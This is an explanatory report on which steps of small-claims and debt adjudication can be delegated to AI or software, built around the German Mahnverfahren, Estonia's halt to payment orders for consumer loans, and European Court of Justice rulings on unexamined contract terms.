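# Which Decisions Can Safely Be Delegated to AI in Low-Stakes Adjudication

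## From claim to enforceable order: the steps and the checks

Low-stakes adjudication means deciding legal disputes over small sums or penalties, such as an unpaid phone bill, a parking charge or a hospital invoice. Courts, tribunals (specialised bodies that decide cases outside the ordinary courts) and private arbitrators handle millions of these cases a year, and in most of them only one side takes part. Claimants lodged 571,250 claims at the county court in England and Wales between April and June 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). The court issued 368,000 judgments in the same months, and 94% were default judgments, which a claimant wins because the defendant did not respond. Defendants contested 82,000 claims, the Law Gazette reported, and 12,000 went to trial. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic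 Highs* (2025) estimates that businesses in the United States filed up to 4.7 million debt suits in 2022.

Courts handle large numbers of claims by running an adjudication pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps that takes every claim from filing to an enforceable decision. Software already performs some of these steps, and AI could perform more, but whether that is safe depends largely on the step.

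### An €800 claim, step by step

Suppose a furniture shop in Vienna believes that Marta, a customer in Bologna, never paid €800 for a table. Because they are in different EU countries, the shop can use the procedure in *Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006* (2006), which covers cross-border money claims that the debtor is unlikely to contest. The court issues a payment order based on the creditor's statement alone, and the order becomes enforceable if the debtor does not object in time.

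The shop first fills in a standard form with the parties' names and addresses, the sum, any interest, the reason for the claim and a description of the evidence. It declares that the information is true to the best of its knowledge, and it risks a penalty for a deliberate falsehood. Because Marta is a consumer, the shop must file in Italy. Many of the serious mistakes are made at this stage, when the shop decides who owes what and the court has not yet decided anything. The shop may have confused two customers, overlooked a bank transfer or charged too much interest.

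The court then uses the form alone to check whether it is complete, whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the claim "appears to be founded". The court may automate this check, and no judge has to take part. If the shop left something out, the court normally lets it add the missing information. If only part of the claim passes, the court offers an order for that part. A mistaken refusal delays the shop, which cannot appeal but can file again. A mistaken pass is harder to spot, because a form can be complete and still contain a false figure.

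The court then issues the order, normally within 30 days of filing, and has it delivered to Marta, a step lawyers call "service". Marta may sign for the document, or the server may leave it in her mailbox if her address is certain. If she moved last year and the shop's records are out of date, she may never learn of the claim. In the default-judgment procedure common in the United States, the debtor first receives the creditor's complaint, and the court makes an order only if the debtor doesn't respond. American rules on service can be looser. In many places the creditor only has to send the papers by first-class mail to the last known address, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020). Authorities in three states have also taken action against plaintiffs over "sewer service", in which the server doesn't deliver the papers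 but swears to the court that they arrived.

Marta now has 30 days to object. An objection is a statement, usually without reasons, that stops the automatic order and sends the case to ordinary proceedings. If she sends nothing, the order stands. She may be silent because she knows she owes the money, because she cannot afford a day off work, because she does not recognise the company (a common complaint when the original creditor has sold the debt), or because the envelope went to her old flat. The court cannot tell which, because it receives no reply in any of these cases. Pew Charitable Trusts found some evidence for each explanation but little on how common each one is.

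At this point a court could carry out a merits check, an examination of whether the claim is legally and factually justified. The European procedure has no such step after the first look at the form, and the order itself must warn Marta that the court did not verify the shop's information. American default judgments usually come without any finding on whether the debt is valid, the amount correct or the defendant the right person. Some states demand more. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, set out seven requirements that the Los Angeles court checks when a debt buyer, a company that purchases overdue debts, asks for a default judgment. The file must contain, among other things:

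- a contract or account statement showing that the defendant agreed to the debt;
- sworn evidence for the balance and for the date of the last payment, which must lie within the four-year limit for suing;
- the chain of ownership from the original lender to the company now suing.

In Marta's case, this kind of check would require someone to read the sales contract and the payment record. An error here matters more than an error in the form check, because nobody will look at the substance again unless she acts.

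Once the 30 days have passed, the court verifies the date of service and declares the order enforceable. Marta can still ask for a review, but only on narrow grounds, such as late delivery that was not her fault or an order that the court clearly should not have issued. The shop can then enforce the order under national law, typically against wages or a bank account. By now the debt may have grown. In one Maryland study cited by Pew Charitable Trusts, courts added an average of $512 in costs, fees and interest to an average principal of $2,811. Enforcement can introduce new errors, such as targeting the wrong account, but when people wrongly lose money at this stage, it is usually because of earlier mistakes.

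### What "low-stakes" leaves out

"Low-stakes" usually means that the sum in one case is small, and by that measure the label fits. The median consumer judgment in England and Wales was £602 in the second quarter of 2026, and 45% were below £500, according to the *Q2 2026 Summary* (2026) from Registry Trust, which keeps the register of judgments.

A sum that a furniture shop writes off without noticing may be a month's rent for the customer who owes it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes a woman in Michigan who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill that she did not know she owed. In Missouri, collectors seized money from 13,000 bank accounts in 2012 and emptied more than 7,500 of them. In 35 states, a judgment can follow the debtor for at least ten years.

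Small errors can add up to a large sum when they are repeated across many claims. The 322,076 consumer judgments in England and Wales that quarter came to about £566 million, and one figure, £283, appeared 6,486 times. The register does not include a reason, but so many identical sums look more like a standard charge or a few bulk claimants than 6,486 separate disputes. If all those claims were bad for the same reason, such as a fee the contract did not allow, the mistake would cost debtors about £1.8 million in three months, yet no single debtor would have more than £283 at stake or much reason to fight. This is a practical concern because filing is concentrated. Ten plaintiffs brought 80% of Connecticut's debt cases in 2024, so a fault in one company's template can affect much of a court's workload.

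Automation makes the problem worse but also easier to fix. While tired clerks make scattered mistakes, a program with a faulty rule makes the same mistake in every case the rule covers. Once someone notices, a single correction fixes it for all of them.

### Four grades of delegation

"Letting AI decide" covers several quite different arrangements. A useful way to sort them is by delegation grade, meaning how much of the work the court hands over.

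1. AI finds and cites evidence, and humans do the rest. The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for Los Angeles searches the case file for each legal requirement and links its answer to the passage it relies on. It also marks each requirement as satisfied or not, which puts it near the top of this grade.
2. AI drafts and a human decides. In a 2025 British tax case a tribunal judge stated openly that he had used AI to help produce his decision, an example that Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, noted in a speech (Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*).
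3. A machine issues the decision and a human looks only if someone objects. Germany's domestic payment order works this way. All the federal states have automated the procedure, and the court does not examine whether the claim is justified, according to the German page of the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*.
4. A machine decides with no ordinary human review. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects some businesses to choose AI-driven arbitration because it will be the cheapest option. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AI in Arbitration*, the text of that speech, Vos is fairly relaxed about the prospect, since the parties would have agreed to it. Imposing machine decisions on people in court is, for Vos, a different thing.

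The boundary between drafting and deciding is weaker than it appears in the list. Vos predicts in Legal Futures that a judge who receives 1,000 machine recommendations will approve them under pressure of time and money. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, also makes approval more likely. The arrangement would still look like grade 2 on paper because a human would sign every order, but it would give debtors little more protection than grade 3.

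### Two kinds of error and four ways to catch them

A court can grant an unjustified claim or refuse a justified one. Under the European procedure, these errors have unequal consequences. The shop can file again if its justified claim is refused, while Marta faces an enforceable order if she stays silent. A wrongful refusal still does harm because late payment is, according to the regulation's preamble, a major reason why businesses become insolvent, especially small ones.

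A single accuracy figure can hide a failure to catch bad claims. If 5 of 100 claims are unjustified, a program that grants every claim is right 95% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. Worledge and colleagues therefore separately report the share of invalid cases that reviewers reject and the share of valid cases they accept. Evaluating any system that decides money claims requires both figures.

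Courts have four main ways to find errors once a pipeline is running. The first is the objection, as when Marta sends back a form and the automatic order lapses. In an appeal, a higher or different decision-maker reviews a decision the court has already made, which usually takes more effort than an objection. In a spot check, the court draws a sample of decisions, at random or by risk, and a human fully reviews each one, whether or not anyone complained. The Los Angeles researchers in effect did this when they re-examined 188 cases that had ended in default judgment and found defects the court had missed. Escalation moves a case from the automatic track to a human before the decision if the case crosses an escalation threshold, which is a rule or score such as a sum above a set limit or a missing document.

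Spot checks and escalation are important where most debtors do not respond because, unlike objections and appeals, they do not require the debtor to act.

How much error remains after all this is a matter of multiplication:

errors left standing = number of decisions × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions that a check finds, and the formula assumes that the court then corrects them. Suppose a court issues 100,000 orders a year, 4% of them are wrong, and its checks find a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the 4,000 wrong orders, 3,000 remain uncorrected. If debtors lose €800 on each, they lose €2.4 million in total. The court could halve the remaining errors by cutting the error rate to 2% or by raising the detection rate from 25% to 62.5%. It should calculate the losses from wrongful refusals separately, because the error and detection rates will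 differ.

People tend to forget that the number of surviving errors depends on the number of decisions. Technology has made it profitable to sue over smaller balances, the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom said in The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026). If filings double and nothing else changes, the surviving errors also double, even though the system is as accurate as before.

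### Two starting positions

People who want more automation point to the delay and cost of the current courts. Small claims in England and Wales that reached trial in the second quarter of 2026 had taken a median of 41 weeks to get there. Briggs describes very poor access to justice for people with small and moderate claims, because lawyers cost too much relative to the sums at stake. He also expects a flood of new claims now that anyone can draft one with AI. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, predicts that machines will decide many routine cases as reliably as judges, and far faster and more cheaply.

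The opposite position starts from the person subject to the order, who loses the same share of wages to a wrong order however little it cost the court to produce. Vos, who accepts much of this too, argues that a final judicial decision is a citizen's last chance to assert a right, so people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent and after legislation. Briggs guesses that taxpayers would let a robot settle a quarrel over a second-hand kettle but would want a human where a home or financial ruin is at stake. Briggs admits that this line is hard to define, and an €800 debt could fall on either side of it, depending on who owes the money.

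The two camps are partly talking about different cases. The 41-week wait applies to defended claims. Most of the unnoticed wrong orders are in undefended claims, which don't wait for a trial. Automating undefended claims will therefore shorten the queue for hearings only if the court moves the staff this frees into hearing cases.

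## Germany: payment orders issued by computer

Germany began automating its undefended money claims more than forty years ago. In the payment-order procedure, the *Mahnverfahren*, a creditor can obtain an enforceable order without a judge reading the claim, and usually no other court employee reads it. The software applies fixed rules and predates modern AI, but it is probably the longest-running example of grade 3 delegation, in which a human reviews the case only if someone objects.

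The law had to change before computers could issue payment orders. Courts used to check whether the facts a creditor alleged would support the claim if they were true. Applications piled up in the late 1960s, and the state of Baden-Württemberg began to study automation. The federal parliament then abolished the check, despite heavy criticism from legal scholars. Section 689 of the Code of Civil Procedure now allows machine processing and sets a target of dealing with each application by the next working day. The local court in Stuttgart introduced the automated procedure on 1 October 1982 and the other states followed in stages, according to *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), a report by Baden-Württemberg's statistical office. Twelve courts now handle the whole country's applications with the same software.

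### From form to enforceable title

Suppose a gym in Stuttgart wants €400 in unpaid fees from Jonas, a former member who lives in Cologne. The gym applies to the court responsible for its own region, which is convenient for companies that file thousands of claims. *The German order for payment procedure (Mahnverfahren)*, by Šijanski and Barber, described the steps around 2006, and the basic sequence is still the same.

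On the form, the gym names the parties, the sum and the court that would hear any dispute. It also declares that the claim does not depend on anything the gym still has to do for Jonas. It identifies the claim by picking a number from a catalogue of standard claims, which had 46 entries when Šijanski and Barber wrote (number 4 was repayment of a loan). Only a creditor whose claim is missing from the catalogue has to describe it in words. The gym does not have to argue its case or attach the contract.

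The computer then checks whether the application meets the formal requirements, whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the entries are complete and consistent. If the gym has made mistakes it can fix, the system generates a letter listing them and a form for the reply. A few checks concern the substance of the claim. For example, the program will refuse an order if the interest claimed is above the legal limit.

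If the application passes, the court sends Jonas the payment order. The order must state that the court has not examined whether he owes the money. He has two weeks to pay or object, and he can object using the enclosed form or an ordinary letter. Once he objects, the case goes to trial only if he or the gym requests it, and the gym must then set out its claim properly.

If Jonas does nothing, the gym can apply for an enforcement order within six months of the first order's delivery. It must declare any payments Jonas has made in the meantime. The computer issues this second order too, with a printed seal instead of a signature. In Stuttgart the whole process takes an average of 42 days from the first application.

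The enforcement order has the force of a default judgment, and the gym can send a bailiff straight away. Jonas now has another two weeks to object. An objection at this stage automatically sends the case to trial but does not stop the bailiff, so Jonas must also ask the court to suspend enforcement. If he does not object, the order becomes binding after the two weeks, according to BayernPortal, the Bavarian government's services website. It then remains enforceable for 30 years. Each new enforcement request restarts that period, according to Caritas' debt-advice page *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren*, so a persistent creditor can pursue Jonas for the rest of his life.

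No one in this sequence decides whether Jonas owes €400. He may have cancelled his membership in time, or paid in cash. The computer has neither the contract nor any cancellation letter, and it would issue the same order whether or not he owed the money.

### Cases the computer does not handle

The program refers an application to a *Rechtspfleger*, a legally trained court officer who is not a judge, when the sums are unusually high or the entries seriously inconsistent. These checks catch odd-looking claims, but they cannot distinguish a false claim for an ordinary amount from a true one.

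Officers also handle orders that the court must deliver abroad and those against members of foreign armed forces stationed in Germany. Bavaria had only 1,593 of these in 2020, about 0.25% of its applications, according to Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), the annual report of the state's court of audit. More human work arises after the order is issued. Bavaria's payment-order court had 12.5 million old cases on file in September 2022, and that year its staff received almost 16,000 requests to transfer an old title to a new creditor or other legal successor. These requests often raise difficult legal questions, and the officer must give written reasons.

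The procedure is open in principle to any claim for a fixed sum in euros, as Europäisches Justizportal's *Europäischer Zahlungsbefehl* states. Section 688 of the Code makes three exceptions:

- claims by businesses under consumer credit contracts whose effective annual interest rate was more than 12 percentage points above the official base rate when the customer signed;
- claims that depend on something the creditor has not yet done;
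- claims against people whom the court could reach only by public notice, because nobody knows where they live.

Parliament created the credit exception because lenders had abused the procedure. After parliament abolished the merits check, lenders used the procedure to obtain titles for claims that a court would probably have rejected had it examined them. In 1990 parliament closed the procedure to the most expensive loans, and lenders must now enter the contract date and interest rate on the form. If the base rate was 2% at signing, a lender can use the procedure for a loan at 13% but not for one at 15%. This reduces the merits check to a subtraction, which a computer can do. The check still depends on the lender entering the right rate and identifying the claim as a loan.

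### What the figures show

German courts received about 4.8 million applications in 2019, down from 8.6 million in 2005. *Überschuldungsindex 2025* (Mantseris, 2025), a yearly index of household over-indebtedness, reports that national numbers rose in 2024 for the second year running. North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, recorded 1,802,138 procedures in 2025, according to its justice ministry's table *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (JM NRW, 2026). That was 6% more than in 2024 and 42% more than in 2021.

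Creditors are mostly businesses and their representatives. In Baden-Württemberg, private individuals filed about 15,000 of 337,000 applications in 2023, or 4%.

The Bavarian auditors found that the computer processed 90% of applications without a case worker. Their follow-up, Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *ORH-Bericht 2023 TNr. 47 Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren* (2026), reports that this share has continued to grow. Despite this automation, each application cost the state about €17 in both 2004 and 2020, because the number of applications fell by 57% while the court cut its staff by only 38%.

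About two-thirds of applications end in an enforcement order. The Stuttgart court has completed roughly 30 million procedures since 1982 and issued more than 20 million such orders. In the remaining third, the debtor paid or objected, the post office could not deliver the payment order, or the creditor gave up. The court's totals do not separate these outcomes.

Germany does not appear to publish an objection rate. The nearest substitute is the number of trials that began as payment orders. Bayerisches Staatsministerium der Justiz's *Justizstatistik in Zivilsachen, Familiensachen, Straf- und Bußgeldverfahren sowie in Ermittlungsverfahren* (2025) lists 35,568 such cases completed by Bavaria's local and regional courts in 2024, about 5% of the number of new payment-order procedures (689,486). The national ratio fell from 9.6% in 2005 to 6.7% in 2019. The reason is unclear, but creditors may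 have become more careful, or debtors less inclined to defend themselves. The true objection rate is almost certainly higher than these ratios, because a creditor who meets an objection can drop the claim before trial.

No figure exists for the share of final orders that were unjustified, which is the most important number. Official statistics measure workload. The monthly return in REVOSax's *Justizstatistik*, from Saxony's official collection of regulations, sorts procedures by whether the court handled them conventionally, by computer or outside the computer system. If 1% of Stuttgart's enforcement orders were wrong, that would affect more than 200,000 people in one state. Nobody knows whether the real share is 0.1% or 5%.

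### Can silence stand for consent?

Defenders of the procedure usually start with how easy it is to object. Jonas receives an official letter warning him that nobody has checked the claim. He can stop the process in a few minutes, free of charge and without giving reasons. He has good reason to object if he does not owe the money, so if he stays silent, he probably owes it.

This argument is sound, but its strength depends on how much more often people object when they don't owe the money than when they do. Suppose a court issues 1,000 orders, of which 50 are unjustified. If 30 of the people wrongly targeted object, along with 50 who do owe the money, 920 orders go through and 20 of them are wrong. The error rate falls from 5% to 2.2%. If only 10 of the people wrongly targeted object, 940 orders go through and 40 are wrong. The error rate is then 4.3%, so the lack of an objection is almost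 no evidence that the money is owed. No German data show which example is closer to reality.

Defenders also argue that the procedure is fair even if some silent debtors owed nothing, because everyone gets two chances to object and those who waste both must accept the result. Šijanski and Barber take roughly this view, writing that a debtor who fails to object "out of negligence" can still object to the enforcement order. Negligence reasonably describes debtors who read the letter and ignored it, but not those who never saw it or could not understand it.

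**People who never read the letter.** If Jonas is out, the postal worker can leave the order in his mailbox, and it counts as delivered. The second letter normally goes to the same address, so if he is in hospital for two months or a flatmate throws away his post, he will probably miss both. The second chance may then help him little, but it does help some people. In 22% of the Bavarian trials that began as payment orders, the debtor had missed the first deadline and the court had already issued an enforcement order. A debtor who missed the second deadline through no fault of their own can also ask for more time, but generally only within a year after it expired. Because the order can be enforced for 30 years, the debtor may not learn of it until much later. If Jonas had already moved out, the delivery was invalid and the deadline never began, but to prove this he would have to challenge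 an official delivery record.

**Some recipients do not understand the order.** It describes the debt in a few standard words and may name an unfamiliar debt buyer. Some recipients read little German, and others are too overwhelmed by debt to open official post. There seem to be no figures on how many fail to object for these reasons. A failure to object is especially weak evidence that the amount is correct, because someone who owes €300 and receives an order for €400 may not realise that they can contest only the difference.

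**Targets of invented claims.** A fraudster does not need to forge a contract, because the court does not require one. The applicant does have to give a name and address, and must pay the fees before the court issues an enforcement order. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has also treated applying for automated orders on a fictitious claim as computer fraud. But prosecutors can act only if somebody notices the fraud, and the people most likely to notice are those who would have objected to the order anyway.

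### Would a merits check help?

Supporters of the system reply that a merits check would achieve little. Austria introduced a limited one in 2002, but the clerks who carry it out have many applications to process and only the few facts on the form to judge by. Jonas knows better than any clerk whether he cancelled his membership. An ordinary lawsuit wouldn't necessarily protect him either, because if he ignored it, the judge would treat the gym's factual claims as true and give a default judgment.

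The reply is convincing where the creditor has the facts wrong, because no one can detect a false claim from the creditor's own account, and a useful check would require documents, as in Los Angeles. It is much less convincing where the creditor has the law wrong. Before giving a default judgment, a German judge must still decide whether the alleged facts justify the claim, and so can catch an unlawful fee or an extortionate loan even if the debtor never responds. Automation removed this protection from payment orders. The interest-rate rule restored it for one type of contract, and European Court of Justice rulings on consumer contracts have since led Estonia's courts to go further. A debtor can sometimes sue to stop enforcement of a final order that the creditor obtained by grossly unfair means, but that again requires the debtor to act.

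Officials have tended to judge the procedure by how well it serves creditors and the budget. In Bayerische Staatsregierung's press release *Automatisiertes gerichtliches Mahnverfahren und Online-Beantragung von Mahnbescheiden* (2021), Bavaria's justice minister, Georg Eisenreich, praised it as simple, safe and inexpensive access to justice, and the release called the court a successful example of creditor protection. The state's auditors, whose remit was economy, examined staffing, postage and computing costs but did not test whether the orders were right. German tax law requires officials to review a random sample of automatically processed cases. The payment-order rules have no such requirement, so the courts have no routine way to find out how many of the people who did not respond owed the money.

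## Estonia: why courts stopped issuing payment orders for consumer loans

In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge". The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project or the ambition to start one. At the time the ministry was developing two machine-learning tools for the courts, one to transcribe hearings and one to anonymise decisions.

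Estonia has a semi-automated payment order procedure for claims of up to €8,000. It dates from 2006, as the judge Kai Härmand noted (2023, in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements*). In 2025 the courts stopped using it for consumer loans, though the software had not malfunctioned. Judges had concluded that they were obliged to check whether lenders had granted the loans responsibly, and that the procedure gave them no way to do so.

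### How the Estonian order works

Suppose an online lender claims €3,000 from Kristjan. He borrowed €1,800, and the other €1,200 is interest and fees. The lender applies for a payment order through the national e-File system, and the application goes to the Pärnu County Court department that handles these orders for the whole country.

The lender names the parties and the sum, outlines the basis of the claim and briefly describes the evidence it could use in a lawsuit. It does not have to attach the loan contract. The software generates and sends the documents and tracks deadlines. Court staff still determine jurisdiction and make sure the papers reach the debtor, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026). An assistant judge, who has their own legal powers but is not a judge, is in charge.

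The court first sends Kristjan a payment proposal. He has 15 days to object and doesn't have to give reasons. If he does nothing, the court issues the order and the lender can take it straight to a bailiff. Unlike a German debtor, he gets no second chance to object. He can only appeal, for example on the ground that the claim is clearly unfounded.

In 2022 this department handled about half of all civil cases, and the Estonian Ministry of Justice thought the procedure was simple enough to automate fully one day. Chief Justice Villu Kõve had said in 2020 that AI might handle standard matters from start to finish if they involved no discretion, with humans stepping in only for disputes or appeals, an arrangement that would be grade 3 delegation.

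Whether a computer can safely decide on payment orders for consumer loans depends on what the court has to check. Since 2018 Estonian law has barred payment orders for loans that cost more than the legal maximum, and for consumer contracts whose late-payment interest is more than three times the statutory rate. A computer can apply limits like these, as in Germany, but they cover very little. A rate below the limit may still be unfair in a particular contract, and so may a €40 fee for every reminder letter. *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs* (Kalamees, Sein and Saare, 2025), a University of Tartu study for the justice ministry, found that the procedure's rules did not let the court examine any other standard term on its own initiative.

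### The courts stop

Before granting a loan, a lender must assess whether the borrower can repay it. In November 2023 Estonia's Supreme Court ruled that lenders must prove they did this even in payment-order proceedings, and that courts must check it even if the borrower does not complain. It reasoned that a lender who skips the assessment has no valid agreement on interest, and that judges must always take an agreement's invalidity into account. Much of the €1,200 that Kristjan supposedly owes on top of his loan could depend on whether his lender made the assessment. Yet the code of procedure still did not require the lender to submit any evidence about it.

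The courts and the payment-order department eventually agreed not to process consumer-credit claims for the time being, as ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reported. Härmand, who headed the civil division of Harju District Court, explained that a judge in an ordinary case can compare the alleged facts with the evidence, which is impossible in payment-order proceedings. Härmand also objected that "we're just creating more debtors." According to Kalamees and colleagues, by late 2025 the courts were asking for the loan contract in some of these cases.

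Maris Juha, another Harju judge, described the case files in ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*. Some lenders justified loans to insolvent customers by pointing out that the monthly payments were less than half the customer's income. Others checked income with the tax authority but asked for no bank statements, and paid out within minutes. When borrowers fell behind, a refinancing loan combined their debts, and interest and penalties then accrued on the total.

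This is alarming, but it comes from loans that ended up in court, which are probably worse than average. Jonna Pechter, the head of Bigbank, said the bank always checks its borrowers and blamed lenders who hand out money without further analysis. Even if Pechter is right, the court could not have told the two kinds of lender apart, because both would have submitted the same form without documents.

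Debt collectors thought the suspension would hurt the debtors it was meant to protect. Argo Virkebau, whose company owns the collection agency Julius Inkasso, told ERR News that the fees for a lawsuit were around 20 times higher for the debtor. "The client has a debt, the debt remains," he said. He also warned of years of delay and a tenfold increase in workload.

Virkebau has a point about borrowers whose loans were lawful, since they gain nothing from a judge's check and may have to pay for it. But Pechter expects that many quick-loan lenders who go to court will recover only the principal. If Kristjan's lender never looked at his finances, the €1,200 would probably outweigh the extra fees for him. Nobody seems to have counted which group of borrowers is larger, though it matters a great deal.

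The expected surge in lawsuits had not arrived by the end of 2025. Luha's *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025* reports that the courts received 31,120 payment-order matters that year, 34.3% (about 16,200) fewer than in 2024. Ordinary civil matters rose by 6.5% (about 2,300) to 37,538. Even if all the additional cases were loan claims that would once have gone to Pärnu, about 14,000 claims did not reach the courts. Lenders may have been waiting for a new law, settling with borrowers or giving up on loans they could not defend. Some of the drop may also be unrelated to loans.

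### The European rulings on silent debtors

The Estonian judges were following a line of European Court of Justice decisions that began long before the suspension. Those decisions rest mainly on a 1993 directive under which an unfair standard term in a consumer contract does not bind the consumer. A term is standard if the business wrote it in advance and the customer could not negotiate it. The Court reasons that consumers often do not know their rights and will not invoke them, so the directive gives them little protection unless judges apply it on their own initiative.

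*Banco Español de Crédito* (C-618/10), decided in 2012, concerned a Spanish car loan with 29% interest on late payments. The local court struck out the interest clause although the borrower had not objected, which Spanish law did not allow in payment-order proceedings, and the bank appealed. The European Court held that the Spanish rule broke EU law, because a court that already has the necessary facts must be able to assess the clause at any stage. Otherwise a lender could deprive its customers of protection by applying for a payment order instead of suing. Estonian lawyers asked that year whether the ruling would end their own fast procedure. But an Estonian court, unlike the Spanish one, normally did not have the contract.

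In *Finanmadrid* (C-49/14, 2016), no judge had examined the contract. A customer had borrowed €30,000 with three guarantors and missed several months of payments. The lender ended the loan early and applied for a payment order against all four, none of whom paid or appeared in court. A court registrar, an official who is not a judge, then closed the proceedings with an enforceable decree. When the lender asked the court to enforce it, the judge found that Spanish law barred any examination of the contract at that stage because the decree was final. The European Court of Justice held that if the official who handles the application has no power to assess the contract's terms, the court that enforces the order must have that power.

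*Profi Credit Polska* (C-176/17, 2018) dealt with the same problem that Estonian courts faced, that the file lacks the evidence that matters. A Polish borrower had signed a blank promissory note, a written promise to pay, and the lender later filled in the amount. The lender sent the court the note and papers showing that it had ended the loan. These were enough for a payment order but did not show whether the claim rested on an unfair term, which the court could examine only if the borrower objected. To object, the borrower had to state reasons, facts and evidence within two weeks and pay three-quarters of the court fee. The European Court of Justice found this combination unlawful because it created a considerable risk that borrowers would not object.

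*OPR-Finance* (C-679/18, 2020) extended the duty from unfair terms to irresponsible lending. A Czech borrower had taken out a loan at a distance and stopped paying the instalments. The lender sued without offering any evidence that it had assessed the borrower's finances. The borrower did not object, although under Czech law a failure to make that assessment would have voided the contract. The European Court held that the national court must examine on its own initiative whether the lender made the assessment, and apply the consequences if it did not. Because the case was an ordinary lawsuit, the ruling does not directly settle what a court must do with a payment order. Kalamees and colleagues think the same duty very likely applies, since the rules on credit and on unfair terms have the same purpose. In summer 2025 a Slovak court asked the European Court whether judges must be able to check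 the lender's assessment when they enforce a debt.

*SPV Project 1503* (C-693/19, 2022) concerned Italian payment orders that had become final because the debtors did not object. Under Italian law, a final order also settled the validity of the underlying contract terms, even though no court had examined them. The European Court of Justice held that the enforcing court must still be able to assess the terms, if necessary for the first time, despite the debtor's failure to object.

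### Which checks a court must make anyway

The rulings do not forbid automatic payment orders, and countries can choose whether to check a consumer contract before the order or at enforcement. But they cannot make every check depend on an objection if consumers are unlikely to object.

The usual defence of payment orders works badly when the legality of the contract is in doubt, because it assumes that people who do not owe the money will object. To object, Kristjan would have to know that lenders must assess their customers, suspect that his lender did not, and understand that the interest might therefore be invalid. He may well believe that he owes the full €3,000, and so have no reason to object.

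It remains unclear how easy it must be to object before a country can rely on objections. In *EOS Slovensko*, another 2018 case, the European Court rejected a Slovak procedure that gave debtors 15 days to object and required them to give reasons. Estonia also allows 15 days but requires no reasons. Kalamees and colleagues still conclude that the Estonian procedure very probably fails the test. They point out that the objection form has a field headed "reasons for objection", which suggests to an ordinary reader that legal arguments are needed, and that many people do not know their rights or fear the cost of a trial. Their conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a prediction about how debtors behave, and the Court has never said how many days would be enough.

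Estonia has few other safeguards if the right to object does not protect debtors. Bailiffs are not allowed to examine the claim behind an order. Kristjan can sue to stop enforcement, but generally only on grounds that arose after the order became final, which excludes an unfair term that was in the contract from the start. The Supreme Court has allowed exceptions, and the Tartu paper argues that it should allow one here too. The paper also describes an absurd result of the current rules, under which an assistant judge who follows the code has to issue an order based on an invalid term, and a higher court has to annul it if Kristjan appeals.

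They suggest two remedies. One is to give debtors considerably more time and a form without the misleading field. The other is for assistant judges to treat every claim from a consumer contract as legally difficult and pass it to a judge, who can demand the contract. The code may already permit this, but it would slow the procedure considerably. It would also affect many claims besides loans, because gyms and phone companies use standard terms too, whereas the 2025 suspension covered only consumer credit.

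A shortage of judges does not excuse a court from deciding whether a term is unfair. In *DSK Bank*, the European Court held that practical difficulties such as a heavy workload do not remove this duty. Under *Ibercaja Banco*, a court that has examined the terms must say so in its decision, give at least brief reasons, and warn the consumer that the terms can no longer be challenged once the deadline passes. An order would not meet this standard merely because the right software produced it.

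The duty to check is of little use if the court cannot obtain the contract. In 2019 the European Court therefore ruled that a court with serious doubts about a claim must be able to ask for the documents before it gives a default judgment. In the same year, in a case between Bondora, a lender registered in Estonia, and borrowers in Spain, it held that a court may also demand the contract in the European procedure. So the Italian court in Marta's case could probably ask the Viennese furniture shop for its terms of sale, although the standard form does not require them.

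Spain has already rebuilt its procedure along these lines. Creditors there must attach documents and state on the electronic form whether the claim comes from a contract between a business and a consumer. If it does, the registrar must notify a judge before the order goes out. A judge who finds a suspicious term can propose a lower sum. If €400 of Kristjan's debt came from unfair reminder fees, for instance, the judge could offer the lender an order for €2,600. If the lender doesn't reply within ten days, the law treats it as having agreed.

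The Spanish solution has drawbacks. It depends on the creditor truthfully answering the question about consumers, and it covers unfair terms but not irresponsible lending. The average case also takes 8.6 months, compared with 42 days in Stuttgart, although Kalamees and colleagues attribute the delay to the rule that the court must notify debtors in person, not to the judge's check.

These rulings are not about AI, but they make it hard to defend a system in which neither the software nor any official ever has the contract. They would not prevent a court from using software to read the contract and mark doubtful clauses for a judge, which would be grade 1 delegation.

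### The reform

The justice ministry had a draft law ready by June 2025. In the explanatory memorandum, the ministry considered changing the payment-order rules so that lenders would have to follow the rules on responsible lending and could not use the procedure to claim excessive sums under consumer-credit contracts. Liisa Pakosta, the justice minister, told ERR News that lenders who grant such loans should not be able to collect them. She announced that AI would screen loan applicants and that the state was developing a positive credit register, which lists the loans people have, not only the ones they failed to repay.

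Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders* reports that quick lenders said they could adapt to the suspension but wanted clear, automatic checks of responsible lending. This is understandable, since a lender who knows the test in advance can make sure its loans pass. Neighbouring Latvia has gone further with automation. Saeima's *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* describes amendments, in force from 1 July 2026, that cover certain debts of up to €15,000.

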